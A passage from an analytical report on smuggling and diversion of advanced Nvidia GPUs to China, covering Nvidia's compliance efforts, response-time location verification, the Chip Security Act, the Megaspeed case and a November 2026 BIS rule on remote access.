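If there are no red flags, BIS guidance lets a seller rely on what its customer says, with no general duty to check it. If there is a red flag, the seller has to resolve it, refuse the sale or ask BIS for a licence.

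This gives sellers little reason to look beyond their immediate customer. A server maker might get a $50 million order from a new Malaysian cloud provider whose papers are all in order. If it ships the servers without visiting the site and half of them end up in China, it probably isn't liable. If it visits first and finds an empty building, it has a red flag and may lose the sale. The visit costs money and can only reduce the server maker's income, unless it prevents a later scandal.

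The definition of knowledge is meant to discourage this kind of calculation, but it is hard to apply to a company that never checked for diversion. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company's failure to send an inspector is rarely enough to prove either, unless there is also evidence of its reason, such as an email.

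A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $340 million for a $170 million order. But a company can usually avoid liability if it doesn't know about the diversion, which weakens its incentive to look for it.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create financial incentives for whistleblowers. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and it was still pending in the House at its last recorded action. Rewards could help with large schemes in particular, since many salespeople, warehouse workers and freight agents see part of them.

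### A phone call in Thailand and an audit at Supermicro

The clearest success came in the case of Zheng, Kelly and English. Nvidia staff in Thailand contacted the company named as the buyer in their $170 million order, and the company had never heard of it. The inquiry probably cost almost nothing, and it worked because the staff did not rely on the people who had placed the order.

Even so, the three allegedly tried again, and the criminal complaints came more than two years after the first order. Until then, other sellers could not have learned about them from public records. Sellers that turn down suspicious orders have little reason to tell their competitors, who may then get the same order under a different name.

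Contacting the buyer would not have exposed the alleged Supermicro scheme. The Southeast Asian company was real and allegedly part of the plan, so it would have confirmed the orders. Supermicro's compliance staff were also checking orders that senior colleagues allegedly wanted approved.

The alleged use of replicas shows how a physical audit can fail too. An inspector who counts servers and reads their labels will find the expected number if someone has put thousands of dummies in a warehouse. Switching on a few of them would have exposed the fraud, and so would asking why a company supposedly using $2.5 billion of servers had so many in storage.

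BIS eventually put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company, and Epoch AI notes that the indictment didn't make the allegations public until long afterward. It isn't clear whether a supplier's report, an intelligence tip or BIS's own inspectors led to the hold.

One stopped order and one alleged scheme about 15 times as large are not enough to calculate a success rate. Companies seldom announce the orders they refuse, so there may have been many more successes like the one in Thailand. There may also be more undetected schemes like the one alleged at Supermicro. The two cases do suggest that sellers are better at detecting a fake buyer than a real buyer who is dishonest.

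### Nvidia's changing account of smuggling

For much of 2025, Nvidia denied that there was any diversion to detect. Quartz reported that summer that Jensen Huang had consistently said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang argued that the machines weighed nearly two tons and were easy to track. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of BIS, had told lawmakers that diversion was happening and called it "a fact".

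Kessler was right. The Singapore charges and the 2024 press investigations were already public. Quartz also cited smugglers who had hidden chips in shipments labelled as tea or toys, or packed them with live lobsters. Huang's point about weight applies to Nvidia's largest racks, but smugglers mostly dealt in eight-GPU servers and single cards.

The admission by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to the Senate in December 2026 that smuggling was taking place was a large change in his position. Two days earlier, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had said that Huang "recanted" in a closed interview (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). Mast said that Huang answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall", and accused him of wilful blindness to the military uses of Nvidia's chips.

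Mast was making a political charge, which is easier to support than a legal one. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Nvidia's remaining defence is narrower than its old one. Huang (2026) said in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them. This could be true even if many chips were diverted, because it does not cover the customers of Nvidia's customers. It also covers only what Nvidia believed, whereas the legal definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of diversion.

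In the same statement, Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share more information with the government. His claim is reasonable, since Nvidia cannot open shipping containers or demand bank records. But Nvidia can decide whom it supplies, and buyers compete for its newest GPUs, so it could demand more information from them than most sellers can. Mollman and Feldman report that Nvidia was still investigating affiliates of Megaspeed that it had learned about from recent press reports. Nvidia could probably have found those companies itself, since reporters did.

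Nvidia has since added a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Huang's testimony. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang. These changes may help if the new staff can stop a sale that the sales team wants, but it is unclear from the testimony whether they can.

### How response times limit where a chip can be

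Location verification could replace some visits with a test that a computer can repeat every day. In the version based on response times, a "landmark" server at a known place sends a random number to a GPU. The GPU signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and the signature shows which GPU replied.

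The landmark server measures the time *t* between sending the number and receiving the answer. If the signal travels at speed *v*, the GPU can be no farther away than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2.

The time is divided by two because the signal has to go there and back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of response time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. A cautious regulator could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. That would raise the limit to 150 kilometres.

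Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A landmark server there could therefore draw the following conclusions:

| Response time | Farthest distance in fibre | Farthest distance at the speed of light | Could the GPU be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Not over fibre |
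| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Just possible |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A GPU in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, should be able to reply within a few milliseconds, so the test is well suited to Malaysia's biggest cluster of data centers. It is less suited to northern Vietnam, because Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border. A GPU there would have to reply to a local landmark within about a millisecond to rule out China, and passing through ordinary network equipment and signing the reply could easily take that long.

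A smuggler can add delay but cannot shorten the time a signal needs to travel. Routing traffic through a Malaysian internet address would hide a GPU in Shenzhen from a simple address check, but the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. A fast, correctly signed answer is therefore strong evidence that the GPU is near the landmark server that contacted it, while a slow one shows very little, since an honest operator may have a bad connection. Using several landmark servers narrows the area where the GPU could be, because each response time sets a maximum distance from that server.

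The method works only if the secret key stays inside the GPU. If someone extracted it, a cheap computer in Malaysia could respond while the GPU worked in China. Nvidia could also misjudge the distance if it allowed too much time for signing, because a computer that signed faster could be farther away than it appeared. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, an allowance that was 10 milliseconds too long would make the estimate up to 1,000 kilometres too short.

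### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it lets customers monitor how their chips perform in different data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters at the time but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

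By December 2026 Nvidia was presenting its GPU location tracking as an anti-smuggling tool. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool combines response times with telemetry, the data that servers automatically send about their own condition. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to only about 2% of the 4.5 million AI chips that McGuire assumes Nvidia made in 2025 alone.

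Nvidia first tied its free Fleet Intelligence tool to commercial benefits. In early November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the new measures also affect sales partners abroad, such as International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a new hub in Malaysia.

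According to 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say whether customers have to add the software to equipment they already own. The article also warns against thinking of Fleet Intelligence as a GPS device or a remote off switch. Nvidia plans to keep inspecting sites after delivery, and it will need to, because a smuggler can choose not to run the software in China.

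When a GPU stops reporting, Nvidia learns that it may be missing but not where it has gone. The GPU could also be broken, in storage or disconnected for security reasons. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs were not reporting for such reasons on a given day, Nvidia would have 1,000 to explain. It would do better to look for whole groups that stop reporting soon after delivery, as they would if someone had packed them up for resale.

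The tool could have made replica servers useless, since a dummy server cannot sign an answer. But the requirement would probably have missed several of the smaller American cases, because EarthMade, Hao Global and Janford Realtor were American companies that bought GPUs in the United States, and none was a neocloud abroad.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of verification. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment gave the bill new urgency. The recorded vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

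The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to issue the requirement. From then on, advanced chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether they have been illegally diverted. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques already feasible when the bill becomes law.

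Despite its reputation as a tracking bill, it does not necessarily require tracking by response time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several mechanisms that would count:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- Periodic certification by an American company, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for and under its secure control.
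- Checks of response times through a trusted landmark server.
- Other methods that the Commerce Secretary accepts.

If Commerce accepted periodic audits alone, a company could comply by passing the same kind of inspection that the Supermicro defendants allegedly fooled. Letting American cloud providers certify their own data centers is probably more reliable, because a provider controls the building and would put a large business at risk by lying. Response times would be most useful for smaller foreign operators, which the seller knows less about.

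Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* says the bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion to restricted users. An amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) placed a notification duty on anyone with a licence "or other authorization" to export the chips. Depending on how BIS read those words, the duty could exclude sellers whose exports needed no licence, as was the case for many who shipped GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand before November 2026.

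A duty to report missing servers would stop a company from quietly ignoring one, but it could also make the company less willing to look for them. Mandatory verification partly solves this because the company can't choose not to look, so the two duties work better together than either would alone.

In July 2026, sponsors planned to attach the bill and two others on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the Senate version of the annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). All three were in the text that House and Senate negotiators released on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote. If the one-year deadline survived the negotiations, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027. The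 bill would not affect chips already in China.

### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions.

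Foster supports the bill and is the only source for those conversations, but Nvidia has since confirmed the main point by deploying Fleet Intelligence and making it compulsory for some customers. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in data centers with cooperative operators. Monitoring 100,000 GPUs does not show whether tracking would withstand a well-funded smuggler who tampers with the hardware.

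Nvidia's chief security officer has also publicly rejected building "backdoors and kill switches" into its products, according to FeedBagel's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declines Senate testimony request from Sen. Warren*. A backdoor would let someone secretly enter a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable it. Either could be dangerous if a hacker found it. A response-time check needs neither, because the GPU only has to sign a number. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that the method protects privacy.

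The objection is stronger against the licensing system Foster plans to propose next. Operators would need a licence to run advanced GPUs, and the system would verify it before a chip could connect. This would make smuggled chips much less useful, which location checks alone do not. But it would also give whoever controls the licences power over data centers around the world, and a fault in the system could stop GPUs that weren't smuggled.

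Huang said at the Senate hearing that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. A government building its own AI systems may not want an American company to receive data about its servers. Some buyers could turn to Huawei, but it produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, so most have no alternative for now. Supporters of the bill say that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went.

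None of these checks would identify the people using a chip. The GPUs INF Tech rented in Jakarta would pass every location test because they were where Indosat said they were. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military, Huang replied that the users were "not my customers".

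## What does the Megaspeed case show?

Megaspeed, a neocloud from Singapore, rented out GPUs in Southeast Asia to customers including Alibaba, as US rules generally allowed. American officials also suspect that some of its GPUs were sent on to China, which would be smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against the company by 24 November 2026. Nobody has established how many of its chips, if any, ended up in China.

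### Who owned and ran the company

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). It took its current name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. By November 2023 Megaspeed no longer listed her as a director, and an entity owned by James Tan, a Singaporean businessman, held all its shares.

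The US also began requiring licences that month for advanced chip sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The timing may be a coincidence, but a Singaporean owner would have helped Megaspeed show sellers that the new requirement did not apply to it.

Who was in charge is less clear. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office to the Commerce Department, based on a *New York Times* investigation, named Tan as chief executive and said he lived in Shanghai. Employees in the company's near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore had said they rarely saw its executives, who were mostly based in China. But a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describes Alice Huang as chief executive in June 2025, more than a year and a half after she gave up her shares. Culper Research quoted an employee who called her "actually still our boss". Culper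 is a short seller, which makes money when share prices fall, so it had a financial interest in the story, but the two departments' description supports its account.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator. The share register is consistent with the claim about shareholders. But Megaspeed's executives mostly lived in China, which is harder to reconcile with the claim about operations, and C4ADS thinks the ultimate owners may have ties to China.

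The location of Megaspeed's real headquarters could matter more than whether any chips are missing. If BIS decided it was in China, sales of advanced chips to the company since November 2023 would generally have needed a licence, even if every GPU had stayed in Malaysia.

### How it became a large customer

Megaspeed convinced Nvidia in 2023 that it was a legitimate customer, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised in *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). The newspaper also reported that customers in China who wanted advanced chips had decided to use an offshore shell company to get around the controls. But Megaspeed was more than an empty shell. It had data centers and at least one very large client, so a seller who called to confirm an order would have been told it was genuine.

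Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold during 2024, from roughly $33 million to almost $3 billion. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that in June 2024 the company was set to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year. It bought through Aivres, which also supplied INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta, and sent servers to sites in Malaysia and Indonesia belonging to its subsidiary Speedmatrix, according to Tom's Hardware. Aivres could lawfully make such sales if it followed the export rules, despite its links to Inspur.

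By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including about 136,000 GPUs. Bloomberg derived both figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Thairath Online's summary of the investigation. The average is about $34,000 per GPU, a normal price for a mixture of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and Blackwells. More than half of the GPUs were Blackwells.

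According to Crypto News Navigator, most of the purchases came in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, the deadline for complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rush doesn't help show whether Megaspeed was smuggling, because an honest cloud provider had the same good reason as a smuggler to stock up before then, even with nowhere to install the servers.

### The missing 50,000

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so, 37% of the total, would have been worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price. The gap has several possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

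The GPUs may have been in storage. US officials found some of Megaspeed's servers still in boxes at a Malaysian data center, so at least once the company had taken delivery before it could use them. But Megaspeed earns its money from rent, and at $2.65 per GPU per hour, the rate implied by Datasection's accounts, it would lose about $3.2 million a day in revenue if 50,000 GPUs sat idle. A delay of a few months while builders finished a data center is believable, but a year would be much harder to explain.

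Part of the gap may also come from how the GPUs were counted. Customs records show what an importer declared, and a server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' figures. Nvidia's staff counted what was in certain buildings on certain days, while the customs records run to November 2025. These differences could easily account for a few thousand GPUs, but a gap of 50,000 is harder to explain this way.

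Megaspeed could have sold or lent servers to other operators in the region. This would generally have been legal if the new holder was not Chinese and kept the servers outside China, although it would be odd for Megaspeed not to have told Nvidia when Nvidia came to count them.

The last possibility is diversion. US officials told *The New York Times* that Megaspeed's sites might have given Chinese customers remote access to the GPUs or re-exported them to China, but Tom's Hardware noted that there was no definitive public proof. The *Financial Times* later described smuggling routes through several Southeast Asian countries and a company linked to Alice Huang that allegedly played a key role inside China. These reports make it more likely that some chips went to China, but they do not connect the 50,000 to specific shipments.

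The highest allegation is that Alice Huang helped ship 240,000 chips into China. That is over 100,000 more than Megaspeed's recorded imports, so the missing GPUs cannot account for all of them. If the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia catalogued stayed where they were, at least 190,000 of the 240,000 must have come from other buyers or through countries whose records Bloomberg did not use.

Electricity use is a rough check on whether the GPUs were running. At the ratio of power to GPUs in the Supermicro case, running all 136,000 would take about 170 megawatts, and running the 86,000 would take about 110. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials had noticed that Megaspeed's imports were too large for the data centers it had disclosed. Many of the GPUs were therefore probably not running at those sites, but electricity use can't show whether they were in a warehouse in Johor or one in Shenzhen.

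### The inspections

Megaspeed received more scrutiny than most buyers of GPUs:

| When | Who | What they found or reported | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | BIS | Nvidia hardware still in boxes at a Malaysian data center | Whether Megaspeed later installed it there |
| June 2025 | BIS and Singaporean officers | A visit to Megaspeed and an interview with Alice Huang; no published findings | What they saw |
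| By December 2025 | Nvidia | About 86,000 GPUs, and "no evidence of diversion" | Where the other 50,000 were |
| By November 2026 | Nvidia | "Substantially" all of the chips, after visits to more warehouses | The exact number, and whether the machines worked |

Nvidia's last statement supports the storage explanation, and it would be strong evidence if the company released the serial number of each GPU its staff saw, along with when and where they saw it. Without such a list, Nvidia could say "substantially" even if thousands of GPUs were unaccounted for. If five percent of the 136,000 were missing, that would be 6,800 GPUs, more than DeepSeek allegedly used.

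The order of events is awkward for the government as well as for Nvidia. The Departments of Commerce and Justice say Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. BIS found the boxes late that year. Yet Megaspeed made most of its purchases the following spring, and Commerce didn't ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, around the time this buying ended. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, after most of the GPUs had left the suppliers.

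Accounts differ on who ended the relationship. Megaspeed stopped ordering after Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on smuggling that summer, according to the letter from Senator Cotton's office, but according to the joint statement, Nvidia stopped selling. Both may have happened within the same few weeks.

Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed also makes its public comments look selective. Six months after barring the company, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed's services were permitted. That is consistent with the refusal, because a company can turn away a customer as a precaution without evidence of a crime. But investors and other suppliers who heard only the public comments would have thought Nvidia was more comfortable with Megaspeed than it was.

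A list kept by one seller can also miss front companies. Screening for Megaspeed's name would not have flagged the Japanese company that allegedly bought Supermicro servers for it. If the allegation is true, Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed were also incomplete, and so was any inspection that relied on them.

### Nvidia's leadership and the inquiries of late 2026

The case became a crisis for Nvidia on 29 October 2026, when *The New York Times*, citing intelligence sources, reported that Jensen Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. It also reported that US officials suspected her of spying for China and steering advanced chips there through Megaspeed. Two weeks later, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. Beijing called the suggestion a smear. The Associated Press has been unable to reach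 her for comment.

The relationship matters for export controls because it could have weakened Nvidia's checks. A compliance officer with doubts about Megaspeed would have been questioning a customer whose executive personally knew Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. Nvidia did eventually bar the company, so the checks did not fail completely. No public evidence shows that Huang intervened on Megaspeed's behalf.

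Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026) reports that the board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November, while its investigation continued. Nvidia's new compliance chief was to report to a board committee. This addresses the problem more directly than the job itself does, because a compliance chief who reported to Huang could face the same pressure as before.

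Nvidia's board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that Jensen Huang's return as CEO "poses no national security risk" (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*). Mollman and Feldman report that Huang later told senators that President Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. Officials can judge whether a person is a security risk, but their assurance is little evidence of where 50,000 GPUs went.

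#### The Entity List

The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed within hours of his return, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The filing of 23 November added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed's Thai arm and its subsidiary Speedmatrix. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them.

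BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or would start to, and did not claim that any of them had done so. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and a committee of officials from several departments can apply it without hearing the company first. The listing therefore shows that the US government took the suspicion seriously, but it does not establish what happened to the missing GPUs.

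The restriction probably made little difference to Megaspeed's supply of new chips from Nvidia, which had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier. But it also applies to other suppliers, and it covers spare parts as well as whole servers.

One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, belongs to Alibaba, according to a CNBC report that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to use all legal avenues to protect its reputation. Apex may be the shell company through which Alibaba rented Megaspeed's GPUs, though neither company has confirmed it. If so, BIS has blacklisted a rental customer over a risk of smuggling.

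Megaspeed did not answer specific allegations. It told the Associated Press that it ran a "legitimate and lawful business" and that press claims about it lacked verifiable evidence. It also said that Alice Huang had left at the end of August 2025, that it had cooperated with BIS inspections, and that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation.

#### What Nvidia knew

The Justice Department leads the criminal case, while several congressional committees are looking more narrowly at Nvidia and the Commerce Department. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's general counsel Tim Teter, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to appear, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). A week later two House Democrats requested records of Nvidia's contacts with the officials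 investigating Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026).

In more than 11 hours of closed questioning on 1 December, Jensen Huang maintained that Nvidia had not known about chips reaching China, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). *Nvidia under fire* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that lawmakers who had questioned both Huang and Teter saw discrepancies between their testimonies.

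A Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent Nvidia, which would be better evidence than anyone's memory. If Commerce warned Nvidia about Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia supplied chips for the spring rush despite a clear warning. If the request for records in May 2025 was the first contact, Nvidia acted within about a month, and Commerce has more to explain than Nvidia does. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

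### Singapore's separate investigation

Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025, three months before Commerce asked Nvidia for records. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says no other country had requested the investigation. Police and customs officers were looking into possible false declarations about server purchases, not breaches of US export controls.

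Singapore police questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport, but did not find enough evidence that she had committed an offence. The authorities suspected that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, and they barred her from returning, according to *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026). Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

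The result is weak evidence about whether the chips went to China, because that was not the offence under investigation. To prove that a buyer lied to a supplier, police need to know what the supplier heard and believed. Singapore had asked for information about Supermicro in 2025 and said in November 2026 that it had received little information or help. Weeks later, American prosecutors alleged that Supermicro's co-founder had secretly supplied Megaspeed. American authorities may already have had some of the evidence that Singapore lacked.

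Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips had passed through his country to others, where his government could not investigate everything. Megaspeed was in Singapore, the servers were mostly in Malaysia and Indonesia, the managers reportedly lived in China and the suppliers were American. No single government could inspect the sites, question the managers and read the suppliers' emails all by itself.

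### One company in two sets of figures

A random check of ten GPUs would almost certainly have exposed a gap as large as Megaspeed's, but only if the inspector had a complete list of what the company had received. Nvidia had sold some of the hardware through server makers, and Bloomberg found the gap using customs records from two countries. Inspectors who work from the operator's own list could find every machine on it and still miss tens of thousands that the operator left off.

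Even a complete count would not show whether Alibaba, a Malaysian bank or nobody was using the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia catalogued.

This makes the case hard to place in estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI gives the missing GPUs, about 111,000 H100e, partial weight as smuggled chips. At the same ratio of H100e per GPU, the catalogued GPUs equal about 190,000 H100e, and the part that Chinese customers used belongs under rental. If the missing GPUs were actually rented to Alibaba from an undisclosed site, the smuggling estimate would fall by up to 111,000 H100e and the rental estimate would rise by the same amount. The difference between the two estimates would change by up to 222,000 H100e, more than a third of the gap between ChinaTalk's medians.

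GPUs in unopened boxes count as neither rented nor smuggled, because nobody in China is using them yet. Megaspeed could later connect them and rent them out, or someone could truck them to a port and smuggle them into China. Rented GPUs could also be smuggled later. For example, one that had served Alibaba in Johor for a year could end up in Shenzhen after the contract ended. Inspectors therefore need to date their counts and check the same serial numbers again before anyone can use the counts to say which route supplied the chips.

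## What does the November 2026 rule change, and what might it cause?

Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule does not forbid the rentals. BIS still regulates the movement of chips, but sellers now also have to ask who will use the chips remotely. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows the agency's 2009 opinion on cloud computing without fully reversing it.

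BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have a 90-day grace period. Some press coverage got the effective date wrong. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), for example, reported that the rule itself would take effect in 90 days.

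The rule's text came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The agency now has to interpret and enforce other officials' work.

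### What counts towards the threshold

The licence requirement applies if a data center provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. One H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold is about 333 B200s, or 42 servers with eight GPUs each. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie for similar figures of 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

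Only the computing power that the data center provides to those companies counts toward the limit, so a site with 10,000 B200s can rent 300 of them to a Chinese company and stay below it, but renting out 340 would exceed it. Exceeding the limit seems to affect the whole site, because the licence requirement, as Morrison Foerster describes it, covers chips for a data center over the limit, not just the chips that Chinese customers will use. A Malaysian operator that rents 340 B200s to a Chinese company could therefore need a licence for its next 10,000, even if a local bank will use them all. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider serving Chinese customers from separate ones.

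The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Data centers are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The rule also covers indirect access, so computing power that a Japanese intermediary resells to Tencent counts as if Tencent had rented it directly.

TPP measures computing speed, not total use, so a Chinese company would exceed the threshold by renting 800 H100s for one day but not by renting 700 for five years. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same run on 760 H100s would take a little over five months and need no licence.

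The rule is less clear about whether an operator must add together the computing power rented by all its Chinese customers. If three Beijing startups each rent 300 H100s at one site, they have about 14 million TPP in total but less than 5 million each. The rule's summary refers to "companies", while its background section refers to "an entity". Law firms differ in the same way, with Morrison Foerster referring to customers in the plural and Wiley to an entity. Counting customers together fits the rule's purpose better, since otherwise a large site could serve any number of small Chinese laboratories.

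Every deal with a known number of chips is well above the limit:

| Arrangement | Chips | Approximate aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | About 2,400, if they were H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| ByteDance and Nscale, Norway | 2,000 B200s | 72 million | 6 |
| INF Tech and Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwells | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent and Datasection | Up to 15,000 Blackwells | 540 million | Up to 45 |
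| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s, mostly planned | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| Tencent and Oracle | 100,000, if they are H100s | 1.6 billion | 132 |

### Chips already in place

The licence requirement also applies when an operator changes customers. If a data center in Thailand bought its GPUs for Thai companies and later rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, BIS treats this as a new end use, and the owner or operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the owner had no part in the original export. Foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts are usually exempt from US export controls, but the rule removes that exemption when someone in the supply chain knows that Chinese companies will use the chips above the threshold.

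Data centers already over the threshold before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is a weaker threat than a fine or prosecution, presumably because it is hard to call something an export when no chip has moved and no customer has changed. A neocloud that hopes to buy Nvidia's Rubin chips next year can't ignore that threat, but one with a full building, a five-year contract with a Chinese customer and no plans to expand might decide to keep the customer and accept the restrictions.

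BIS was similarly lenient in May 2026, when it let data centers keep using chips they had received without a required licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

The grace period gives Chinese developers a reason to use their rented GPUs as much as they can before February. Ninety days is long enough for a training run like V3's on a cluster of the same size, and a developer can download the weights before the operator closes the account.

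### The exemption for recommender systems

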